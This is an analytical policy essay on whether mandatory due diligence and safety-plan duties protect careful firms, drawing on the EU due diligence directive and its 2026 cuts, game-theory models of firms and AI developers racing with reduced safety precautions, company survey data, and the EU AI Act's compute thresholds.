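Opponents of plan duties can fairly reply that a law which changed so little was unlikely to cause leakage. French courts first ordered a company to improve its vigilance plan in December 2023, more than six years after the law was passed, so for most of the years studied a company risked little by writing a thin plan. The French results are good evidence that a lightly enforced plan duty doesn't drive business away. They are much weaker evidence about a duty that forces a company to rebuild its furnaces, and none of these studies measured whether harm rose or fell.

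### Staying below the threshold

Any law that applies only above a certain size gives companies near that size a reason to stay below it. The clearest evidence comes from American power stations. From 2010 the federal government required plants emitting more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions. Yang, Muller and Liang found that the reporting plants cut their emission rates by 7%, but that companies owning both reporting and exempt plants shifted emissions to the exempt ones, leaving no reduction at company level. The NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that emissions rose by at least 25% at some small exempt plants.

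That threshold applied to plants, and a company can quickly move output from one plant to another. Getting a whole company below a threshold is harder. The due diligence directive also covers the parent of a group that reaches the thresholds as a whole, so a company cannot avoid the directive by splitting into subsidiaries. It would have to sell or spin off part of its business, or cut staff. Koetter and colleagues considered staff cuts an unlikely immediate response to the German plans.

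A European company is covered only if it exceeds both an employee threshold and a turnover threshold, so it can escape the duty by falling below either. One with 5,100 employees could outsource its warehouses to a contractor and no longer be covered. This is the only route where the cost of writing a plan might be enough of a motive, because a small change removes the whole duty. Few companies will be close enough to a threshold for this to matter much.

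### Which companies the directive covers

The 2026 changes moved that line a long way. ESG Post's *SOMO’s CSDDD datahub identifies companies affected by EU sustainability directive* gives the original thresholds, and SOMO's *Updated Datahub shows 1,400 corporate groups covered by weakened CSDDD* gives the new ones. SOMO made both counts of covered groups, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports the earlier one.

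| | 2024 directive | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover worldwide | 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover worldwide |
| Non-EU companies | €450 million turnover in the EU | €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Covered groups based in the EU | just under 3,400 | 974 |
| Covered groups based elsewhere | roughly 900 | 473 |

The new thresholds apply only to the due diligence duties, because Article 22 is gone. Companies must comply from 26 July 2029, according to Accountancy Europe (2026).

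The number of EU groups fell by 71% and the number of foreign groups by about half, so the foreign share rose from about a fifth to a third. Part of the rise may be due to SOMO improving its coverage of foreign groups between the two counts. SOMO also warns that most companies don't report their EU revenue separately. Still, one would expect the new rules to raise the foreign share, since the higher employee threshold removes only European companies.

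For foreign companies, the directive is a market-access condition, a rule that applies to anyone who sells in a territory. The US has 182 covered groups, more than any EU country except Germany. An American company that moved its headquarters or factories would still be covered as long as it sold enough in Europe.

The gap between the two turnover tests can favour non-EU companies, but the employee threshold can favour EU ones. A commodity trader based in Geneva with 400 employees and €3 billion of sales, all in the EU, is covered, while the same company based in Rotterdam would be exempt because it has too few employees.

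Most of the firms left uncovered are now European. A covered German group's nearest uncovered rival may well be a mid-sized German company rather than a foreign one. A company that wants to sell a troublesome plant also has many more uncovered buyers at home.

### Threats to leave the EU

A foreign company may be unable to escape a market-access condition by moving, but it can still stop selling in that market. Qatar's energy minister, Saad al-Kaabi, told the *Financial Times* in December 2024 that Qatar would stop exporting gas to the EU if member states enforced the directive's penalties. In a May 2025 letter to the Belgian government, which Reuters later reported, he objected in particular to the transition plan requirement and wrote that Qatar had no plans to reach net zero in the near future.

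In October 2025 he and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, jointly asked EU leaders to repeal the directive or remove its most damaging parts. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, told Reuters in November that staying in Europe would become impossible if the EU tried to enforce the directive on the company's operations worldwide. In March, US Senator Bill Hagerty had introduced a bill to forbid certain American companies from complying with such foreign rules. A company subject to both laws would have had to break one or leave.

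The penalties make these threats more plausible than the cost of planning would. The 2024 text required each member state to set its maximum fine at no less than 5% of a company's worldwide turnover. Suppose an energy company has worldwide sales of €300 billion, including €15 billion in the EU, where it earns a 10% profit (invented figures). Its maximum fine would be at least €15 billion, or ten years of EU profits. Such a company could rationally leave over a small chance of the full fine, whereas one that earns most of its money in Europe would stay and comply. The 2026 changes capped fines at 3%, which in this example is still six years of EU profits.

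An exit might not have reduced any harm. Qatar's gas would have gone to buyers in Asia and produced the same emissions there. ExxonMobil could not have taken its European refineries with it, so it would have had to close or sell them, and the duty might not have applied to the new owners.

Neither had left when negotiators agreed to drop the transition plan in December 2025, about five weeks after Woods spoke. QatarEnergy, the state company, had signed 27-year contracts in 2023 to supply gas to France, Italy and the Netherlands, which would have made leaving quickly expensive. No company had yet had to comply with the law, so their staying does not prove that they were bluffing. The EU was rewriting the law at the time, so both had good reason to threaten to leave whether or not they meant it.

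## How a common duty could protect careful firms

Supporters of mandatory plans expect that a duty on all competitors to have a plan would protect careful firms. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, helps identify when this would happen.

### A game with two firms

Two firms, A and B, sell the same product. Each can be careless or careful, and being careful takes time and money. The table shows their profits in invented units, with firm A's first.

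| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A is careless | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 4 by being careful and 5 by being careless. If B is careless, A earns 1 by being careful and 2 by being careless. Either way, A earns one more by being careless, and B faces the same choice. Both are therefore careless and earn 2 each, although each would earn 4 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

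Suppose a law imposes an expected penalty of 1.5 on any careless firm. A careless firm now earns 3.5 if its rival is careful and 0.5 if its rival is careless, while a careful firm still earns 4 and 1. Both firms therefore choose to be careful and earn 4, and neither pays a penalty. Any expected penalty above 1 has this effect. Each firm gains from the law because it also restricts the firm's rival.

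If the law covers only A, A is careful, but B stays careless because that earns it 5 instead of 4. A earns 1, less than it earned with no law. These figures are profits, but if a careless firm's harm grows in step with its profit, A's harm falls by 2 and B's rises by 3, a leakage rate of 150%. The same penalty therefore has the effect its supporters claim when it covers both firms, and the effect its opponents claim when it covers only one.

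The expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, must exceed 1. If the authorities catch a quarter of breaches, the fine must be above 4, which is everything a firm earns when both are careful. If they catch one in ten, the fine must be above 10, twice the most a careless firm can earn. A firm can't pay more than it has, so legislators can't always make up for weak detection with higher fines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a similar problem with catastrophes, where a company that could never pay for the full damage has a reason to give it too little weight.

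Askell and her co-authors, all then at the AI company OpenAI, also ask how much firms can achieve through trust. Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In the game above, A earns an average of 1 + 3p by being careful and 2 + 3p by being careless, so it prefers to be careless however much it trusts B. Now suppose customers avoid a careless firm when a careful one is available, so that a lone careless firm earns 3 instead of 5. A then earns an average of 2 + p by being careless, and does better by being careful if p is above one half. Whether both firms are careful or both are careless, neither gains by switching alone. In a market like this, a light duty could protect careful firms just by convincing each firm that the other will comply.

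Competition over speed doesn't make every industry careless. Askell and colleagues suggest that in the drug industry, for example, regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures hurt companies enough that they have reason to prevent them. Their concern about AI also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admit may be wrong. If companies that enter late do just as well, companies have little reason to cut precautions for speed.

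### Racing for one large prize

The two-firm game allows only full care or none, while *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets precautions vary by degree. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

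A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works and 0 after a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how far skill, rather than cutting precautions, decides the race.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n teams, each wins with probability 1/n. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds the same small amount of risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

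s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which AI teams can skip safety precautions to improve their chance of winning. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, each chooses a safety level of µ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, µ is the importance of capability relative to safety in winning the race, and e is enmity, or how much each team minds a rival winning. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams is enough to bring them to full safety.

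Surprisingly, knowing more makes the race more dangerous than this. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak gambles on low safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is proportional to its lead over the second team, so a close rival pushes it to cut precautions. Adding teams usually raises the risk. It can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team is then less likely to win a crowded race. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards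 speed.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be safer. They don't model a law, but their set-up can be extended to include one. Suppose a law requires a safety level of at least 0.8 from two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with µ and e at 1. Each team would still prefer a lower level, so both choose 0.8. Each still wins half the time, but the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 20%, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.40.

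If the minimum applies to only one team, the other becomes the favourite. It then has more to lose from causing a disaster, so it raises its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.69. The risk of disaster falls to about 27%, and payoffs rise to 0.31 for the covered team and 0.42 for its rival. This is negative leakage, the opposite of the result in the two-firm game. Partial coverage hurts a careful firm when its rival uses the advantage to take more business carelessly, but it hurts much less, or even helps, when the rival responds by taking more care.

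### When firms are careful without a law

A common duty can protect careful firms only if competition is pressing them to cut precautions. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) tried to identify the races in which this pressure exists. In their model, two developers go through many rounds of work towards a large prize. An unsafe developer avoids the cost of precautions and works s times as fast as a safe one (s now stands for speed), but with probability p a setback destroys everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

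When the prize is large and near, it is worth far more than everything else the developers earn. Two developers share it whether both are safe or both are unsafe. If both are unsafe, they reach it s times as fast, but each loses its share with probability p. Both are better off safe if s × (1 − p) is less than 1, or equivalently if p is greater than 1 − 1/s.

The condition for safety to spread by imitation is stricter. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one, while two developers of the same type each win half. Across one encounter with each type, an unsafe developer therefore wins three times as much as a safe one, before accounting for speed and setbacks, so safety spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

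If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers earn more by taking the risk, so a rule that forces them to be safe makes them worse off. Above 78%, they choose safety without a rule. Between the two, competition makes them careless even though they would all be better off careful. With more than two developers, this middle range grows and the range in which they choose safety without a rule disappears, because one unsafe developer is enough to win the race.

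If the prize is far away, income from each round matters more, and safe strategies usually win. Developers may then be more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

That advice depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average earnings, which leaves out losses to the public. A setback hurts only the unsafe developer or, in one extension, the other racers as well. If a disaster would also hurt people outside the industry, a risk far below 33% could justify a rule.

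In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also find that firms may hold back voluntarily when the risk is high. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They race when this risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

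In between, either racing or restraint can last, because a firm races if it expects its rival to race and holds back if it expects restraint. A law might make the most difference here, because it could settle what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but racing remains possible even when that research moves almost as fast as development at full speed.

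*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some experimental evidence of racing pressure. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned the player more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. That chance could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

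The study did not support its preregistered predictions. Participants chose unsafe development as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. A later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Being ahead appeared to make them more cautious, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The participants weren't running companies, and the exploratory finding about opponents' choices needs to be replicated. If it is, imposing a duty on a firm's rivals may improve that firm's safety more than warning it again about the risk it is taking.

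*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most of these models assume the winner takes everything, whereas several advanced AI systems may coexist. If the firm in second place also earns a lot, firms gain less by cutting precautions, and a smaller penalty is enough to deter them.

### Sanctions for firms that volunteer

Regulators rarely know which kind of race they are dealing with. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose a scheme that doesn't depend on knowing this. Developers choose whether to sign a safety commitment with each other, and only those who sign and then break it are sanctioned, by having their development slowed. In the model, most developers in low-risk races don't sign and continue to take risks freely, while most in intermediate-risk races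 sign and comply.

Part of the reason is that a developer who is willing to sign works safely only if the other developer signs too, so refusing gives that other developer no advantage. The sanctions must also penalise cheating heavily enough, because some developers sign and cheat when sanctions are inefficient.

Experience with two American programmes suggests that industry schemes work better with outside enforcement. Askell and her co-authors compare Responsible Care, in the chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally rate the nuclear programme as more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the federal nuclear regulator, which can impose meaningful sanctions.

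### A weak duty on the wrong firm

A careful firm may also suffer when its suppliers or customers neglect safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for uses such as medical screening. The developer invests in safety first, and then the specialist adds more. The safer the final product, the more revenue they share, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

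In the paper's simplest example, the developer and the specialist split the revenue evenly. With no law, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5, and each firm earns about 0.19. Now suppose a law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway. The product ends up slightly less safe than with no law. The developer's profit rises to about 0.25, and the specialist's falls almost to zero.

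Laufer and colleagues show that a duty on both firms can reverse this. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. A promise would not achieve this, because once the developer has invested, the specialist earns more by adding less than it agreed to. Both firms therefore have a reason to ask for a legal duty, which gives each an assurance that the other can't credibly give.

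In the example with the weak duty, the product ends up exactly at the legal minimum, so the legal floor becomes a ceiling, as critics of minimum standards sometimes say. But Laufer and colleagues prove that a duty on the specialist cannot lower safety in this model if the floor is at or above the level the firms would reach without a law.

In real industries firms differ, so a legal minimum that forces careless firms to improve may be well below what careful ones already do. If customers start to treat compliance as good enough, a careful firm gets less credit for doing more and may drop to the minimum. The duty would still protect it from being undercut, but the public could lose some of the precautions the firm used to take.

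### What the duty needs

From these models, a common duty protects careful firms most reliably when it meets four conditions:

1. It covers the rivals who could take a careful firm's business.
2. Regulators can verify what firms do.
3. The expected penalty is greater than the gain from carelessness.
4. The law sets at least some of the plan's content.

A common duty is hard to apply to every firm when firms or their customers can cross borders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a state, but calls this challenging across states. Askell and her co-authors point out that private AI companies can generally relocate easily, so a national law could lead countries to compete over regulation instead of making development safer.

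Verification matters because a firm needs to know that rivals aren't secretly getting ahead while it holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found instead that information raises the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can't respond if a rival cuts precautions. Regular reporting by firms that can respond to one another is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

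Regulators can easily check that a plan exists, but it is harder to check whether the company's tests were any good. Even the developers of an AI system may not know how safe it is.

The fine for carelessness must grow with the value of winning the race. Suppose winning is worth 100 units and carelessness raises a firm's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The expected gain from carelessness is then 10 units, so if the authorities catch a quarter of breaches, the fine must exceed 40 units to deter it.

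The last condition is the hardest for plan duties to meet. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes this type of law as management-based regulation, in contrast to prescriptive rules, which specify what a firm must do, and performance-based rules, which specify the result.

Suppose each firm in the original game must write and follow its own plan, with an expected penalty above 1 for breaking it. If A writes a strict plan, it has to be careful and earns 1, while B writes a vague plan that permits carelessness and earns 5. A would do better with a vague plan too, so both firms end up careless and earn 2, minus the cost of the paperwork. A careful firm is as exposed as if the law covered it alone, even though the law covers both firms and enforces every plan.

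Some management-based laws avoid this by requiring a regulator or an outside body to approve the plan. Article 22 relied on its 1.5 °C benchmark instead. A plan that takes effect only if rivals adopt equivalent ones would work more like the voluntary commitments described above, but it would bind no one if one important rival refused.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can also support a duty because it will hurt competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a plan costs €2 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 0.1% of sales for a company that sells €2 billion a year, but 10% for one that sells €20 million. If smaller companies then raise their prices or close, the large company may gain more than the €2 million it spends, even if the plan prevents no harm.

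Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of a government-backed slowdown in AI development have warned that it could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Han and his co-authors, in their work on voluntary commitments, likewise warn that heavy regulation makes it harder for start-ups to enter a market and leaves it to a few large companies. In the example of the AI developer and the specialist, the developer profits from a duty on another firm, and the product also becomes less safe.

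A duty can still be useful when a firm supports it out of self-interest. Suppose A would be careful even without a duty, perhaps because its owners insist on it. A duty on B raises A's profit from 1 to 4 and cuts B's from 5 to 4. A has raised its rival's costs, but it has also gained the protection that supporters promise, and B is no longer careless.

The form of a duty is a better guide to whether it protects careful firms than the motives of the companies that support it. A fine for careless conduct costs a small careful firm nothing, whereas a fixed amount of paperwork costs it a lot and may not change what its careless competitors do. A company that wants protection from being undercut should therefore want the law to cover its closest rivals and punish bad conduct, while one that mainly wants to burden its rivals will be satisfied with requirements that it already meets and they don't.

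Exempting small companies, as the EU did in its due diligence directive, keeps the market open to new entrants but leaves careful firms that are covered exposed to competition from exempt rivals. In most versions of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race for a single prize, having fewer teams lowers the risk of disaster. A costly duty that keeps newcomers out could therefore make such a race safer, but it could also enrich the established companies.

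## Did companies want the duty, and did it protect them?

Before the EU drafted its due diligence directive, the European Commission paid for a study of how companies dealt with human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) led the work with two consultancies. The researchers also asked companies whether a common legal duty would level the playing field between them.

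### What companies expected

Smit, Bright and colleagues (2020) surveyed 334 companies and 297 other organisations in spring 2019 for *Study on due diligence requirements through the supply chain*. Two-thirds of the companies that gave their size had more than 1,000 employees, and 39% of those that named a headquarters were based in Germany. The survey asked whether an EU due diligence rule "may provide benefits for business" in four ways.

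| Possible benefit | Companies agreeing | Industry organisations agreeing | Civil society groups agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmonised EU standard | 75% | 63% | 97% |
| A level playing field among EU competitors | 72% | 54% | 94% |
| Legal certainty | 66% | 50% | 92% |
| More leverage over business partners | 61% | 42% | 91% |

Leverage here means that a company can tell a reluctant supplier that the law requires the checks.

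The 72% is 96 of the 134 companies that answered the question. A company could agree that a law may level competition and still oppose it, and Smit and colleagues say they weren't trying to find out which measures respondents favoured. The question also mentioned only EU competitors, so a company worried about Chinese rivals could agree and still be just as worried.

Harmonisation was the most popular benefit, so some companies may also have supported an EU rule because they wanted uniformity more than the duty itself. By 2019, politicians or campaigners in 11 member states had proposed national due diligence laws, and some had already passed. A company that expected more of these laws was comparing one EU rule with several national ones.

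The companies in the survey also selected themselves. The researchers sent it to their own contacts, who passed it on, and other organisations asked to take part. Only 28% of the companies finished it, and the 96 that expected a level playing field were 29% of those that started. The researchers' contacts probably included unusually many companies with human rights staff, though companies that feared a new law also had a reason to answer. Some answers can't have been serious. In Smit and colleagues' published statistics, one company put the yearly cost of following voluntary guidelines at €88,888,888,888, although the largest turnover any company reported was €210 billion.

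### Companies that already did the work

Many of the companies that expected a level playing field were already doing some due diligence. Of the 175 companies that described their current practice, 71% carried out human rights due diligence, in full or in selected areas, and another 7% looked only at the environment or climate. The survey recorded 38 that said they did none or didn't know. If all 96 companies that expected a level playing field also answered this question, at least 58 were already doing some due diligence. The question was about due diligence in general, so the answers don't show how many had a climate plan like the one Article 22 later required.

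Most of this due diligence was shallow. About half the companies doing it checked only their direct suppliers, and far fewer looked further along the supply chain. Still, a legal duty would probably have cost these companies less than it would have cost rivals starting from nothing. The median estimate of current spending was about €94,000 a year, compared with about €100,000 under a mandatory duty, though fewer companies gave the second estimate.

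This pattern fits the claim that a duty protects careful firms. One food and drinks company told the researchers that free-riders were benefiting from the few companies that had started due diligence. But the pattern also fits companies wanting to raise their rivals' costs, and the survey can't distinguish between the two motives.

Companies' reasons for doing due diligence also count against the supporters' assumption that competition discourages care. Asked about their main incentives, 66% of companies chose reputation, 51% investors and 47% consumers. For these companies, the market already rewarded some precautions. Competition may still have limited how far they went, because customers are less likely to notice checks on a supplier's suppliers.

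Companies were also more cautious about benefits to themselves than about benefits to business in general. Smit and colleagues asked companies what they themselves would gain from a new duty to report on due diligence, which is weaker than a duty to carry it out. About 24% expected significant or very significant benefits from more equal standards for EU and non-EU suppliers, while 28% expected none. Answers about equal treatment of companies in different member states were almost the same.

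### Companies and their federations

Industry organisations were less convinced than companies were of each of the four benefits. On the level playing field, 13 of the 24 organisations (54%) agreed and 10 (42%) disagreed, but the sample is too small for the exact gap to mean much. Smit and colleagues also report that most industry organisations preferred the options that were hardest to enforce, while a growing number of multinationals supported a mandatory duty. These companies disagreed among themselves about liability and enforcement.

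Companies also did not agree on which rivals a law should cover. About a quarter wanted a rule for their own industry only, another quarter wanted one for all companies, and a fifth wanted one for companies above a certain size in every industry. A size threshold would have exempted some of the rivals that companies worried about. One company complained that problems often involved small local firms that "free-ride on voluntary standards".

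Barry Callebaut, a cocoa processor, publicly supported an EU policy in March 2019 because it would create a level playing field among companies. It also said the EU should agree action plans with the governments of producing countries. Barry Callebaut and two other companies process around 60% of the world's cocoa, so a law that bound all three would cover much of its competition.

Federations may differ from companies because a federation that needs broad agreement has reason to choose a position its most reluctant members can accept. *CSDDD after the Omnibus I* (2026), by ClientEarth, an environmental law group that opposed the cuts, cites research finding that trade associations were more hostile to strong sustainability laws than their individual members and reflected the views of their less progressive members. The survey gap could also arise because unusually committed companies responded,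 in which case a federation could disagree with them and still represent its average member accurately.

Federations appear to have had better access to the Commission while it prepared the 2025 Omnibus. ClientEarth says the Commission met mostly with certain industry lobbies, and cites an analysis that found 70% alignment between the Commission's proposal and the demands of a few very large trade associations. This doesn't prove that the associations influenced the proposal, because the Commission may have wanted the same cuts anyway.

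In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission had sidestepped the required impact assessment and public consultation. A consultation could have shown more clearly how many companies wanted to keep the plan duty, and an assessment could have estimated how deleting it would affect competition. ClientEarth warned supportive companies that opponents of such laws would overshadow them unless they spoke up.

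### Did careful firms gain under the French and German laws?

Reinsberg and Steinert found no evidence that France's duty of vigilance law had hurt the firms it covered, but this finding can't show whether the law protected careful firms.

Comparing the average profits of covered and uncovered firms can miss the protection a law gives careful firms. Suppose a law covers two firms and shifts €5 million of profit (an invented figure) from the careless one to the careful one. The careful firm has gained the protection that supporters promise, but the average profit of covered firms hasn't changed, so the comparison would find no effect. A better test would separate covered firms that did due diligence before the law from those that didn't, and check whether the first group gained market share or profit from the second.

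The import studies by Marchal, Abdelsalam and Steglich in France and by Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues in Germany measured what firms bought, so they also don't show whether careful firms won business from careless rivals.

Durach and Wang's work comes closer, because they found efficiency gains at companies that implemented the French law thoroughly. But a company that becomes more efficient by understanding its suppliers better would benefit even if its rivals did nothing. The law may have led these companies to make a worthwhile investment without protecting them from competitors.

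BIICL's *Towards New Human Rights and Environment Due Diligence Laws*, which follows an institute study of company practice under the two laws, discusses companies adopting more mature due diligence over time. The laws were meant to improve practice, but supporters of the level-playing-field claim would also need to show that careful firms had held back because of careless competitors, and that the laws removed this pressure.

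### Climate plans after the deletion

The EU deleted the climate plan duty before it applied to any company, so any company with a plan in February 2026 had written it either to prepare for the law or for other reasons. If the companies that were preparing for the law now drop their plans, that would suggest the expected duty had mattered. Most companies will first report on a full year without the duty in 2027, in their annual reports for 2026.

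Those reports will leave out many of the relevant companies. *Final Omnibus 1 Agreement*, by Frank Bold, another group that campaigned against the cuts, says the new thresholds exempt 90% of companies from mandatory sustainability reporting. An exempt company can drop its plan without telling anyone. Companies that must still report have to describe their plan or, if they have none, say whether and when they intend to adopt one.

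The remaining rules give companies some reasons to keep a plan and others to drop it. ClientEarth advises companies to adopt and carry out plans voluntarily, partly because banks, investors and business partners expect them to manage their risks. It also argues that the directive still obliges covered companies to address the climate harm in their operations and supply chains. The plan duty could return if a court struck down the Omnibus, so a cautious company might keep its plan.

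But ClientEarth also warns that a company which reports a plan and fails to act on it could face claims of greenwashing, or misleading the public about its environmental record. A company that openly reports having no plan avoids that risk. So does a company that carries out its plan, but it has to pay for the work. A company with an ambitious plan that it may struggle to deliver might find it cheapest to make the plan vaguer.

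The deletion may also affect how companies respond to the next law. Companies that hired staff and redesigned their investments early spent money that competitors saved by waiting. Some of that spending may still benefit them. But if companies conclude that the EU is likely to withdraw its sustainability laws before they apply, fewer will prepare, so more will have reason to ask for a delay.

### Level with whom?

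Critics of the Omnibus say it made competition within the EU less equal. The 2024 directive included a common civil liability rule that let victims claim damages from companies that breached their due diligence duties. The Omnibus removed that rule in 2026 and left liability to the 27 member states. ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* (2026) says this creates an uneven playing field for both companies and victims.

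Suppose two clothing companies neglect the same duty under the directive and each cause €10 million of harm (the figures are invented). The first company's victims have a 20% chance of winning full damages in court, while the second company's victims have no claim under the national law that applies. Neglecting the duty therefore costs the first company an expected €2 million more. The EU removed its common liability rule before it took effect, so existing differences between national laws remain, and companies have lost the more equal market that the EU had promised.

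ClientEarth says the higher thresholds leave significant parts of agriculture, textiles, mining and construction outside the directive, so careful firms in those sectors may find that most of their rivals at home aren't covered by it.

Defenders of the cuts can reply that they also make competition more equal, because many foreign companies never had these duties. One large industry organisation told Smit and colleagues that the gap with China and the US was "huge", and that supply chains would not improve if only European companies acted. Removing the duty does eliminate a cost difference when a European exporter competes in Brazil with a Chinese firm that sells little in Europe.

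Critics are mainly thinking of rivals within the EU market, while defenders are mainly thinking of rivals in the world market. Frank Bold considers both in one article, calling the climate plan duty key to a level playing field in the EU market and saying that due diligence stops Chinese and US firms from undercutting European standards. The second claim holds only for foreign companies that the directive covers, and mainly for their sales in the EU.

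Equal rules do not necessarily protect careful firms. When neither firm in the earlier two-firm game had a duty, the rules were equal, but both firms chose to be careless. Deleting a duty can therefore equalise legal costs between European and foreign firms while leaving careful firms exposed to competition from careless ones.

What a company stands to gain or lose from an EU duty depends on where it sells and what it would do without the law:

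| | Competes mainly in the EU | Competes mainly outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Would take precautions anyway | Gains, because covered rivals must take them too | Gains little, because many rivals remain uncovered |
| Would not take precautions | Pays for them, but so do covered rivals | Pays for them while many rivals don't |

How much this matters depends on the size of the costs. ClientEarth argues that marginal savings on compliance won't make European companies more competitive, and points to the 2024 Draghi report on the EU economy, which blamed problems such as high energy prices and labour shortages. But if the savings are marginal, careful firms also needed little protection. Both points are weaker for the climate plan, which could have been expensive to carry out.

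A chemicals company that sells in both Germany and Brazil may want the duty to apply in one market but not the other. Article 22 required a company-wide plan, so the company could not limit the duty to one market.

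## Which AI developers the EU and US duties reach

Article 22 applied to companies above a certain size and required one plan for the whole business. Laws on frontier AI instead apply to a developer when it trains a model with enough computing power and, under EU law, also makes that model available in the EU. A developer can therefore have duties for only some of its models.

The laws measure computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs during training. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and the US states' is ten times that.

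### What triggers the EU duty

The EU's AI Act applies to a developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, which means first making it available there in the course of business. Releasing a model for free can also count. The Act applies wherever the developer is based, so it is a condition of market access. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps the model's documentation and deals with the authorities.

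The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Systemic risk is roughly a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

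The threshold may cover more companies than the drafters of the detailed rules expected. They wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, put the number of models above the threshold at about 33. One developer can have several such models, so the two figures may be closer than they look. But the drafters also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update the threshold. A low threshold leaves a careful developer with fewer rivals exempt from the duties, but it also imposes rules written for a handful of very large companies on much smaller ones.

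These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. In the first year, therefore, a developer that complied had no assurance that the Commission would punish a rival that didn't.

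The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also order a model off the market.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The plan comes from the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to show developers how to comply with the Act. None of the four duties explicitly requires a plan. Signing the Code is voluntary. If a developer signs and follows it, regulators presume it complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must prove its compliance another way, and Soder and Prović expect it may face more scrutiny.

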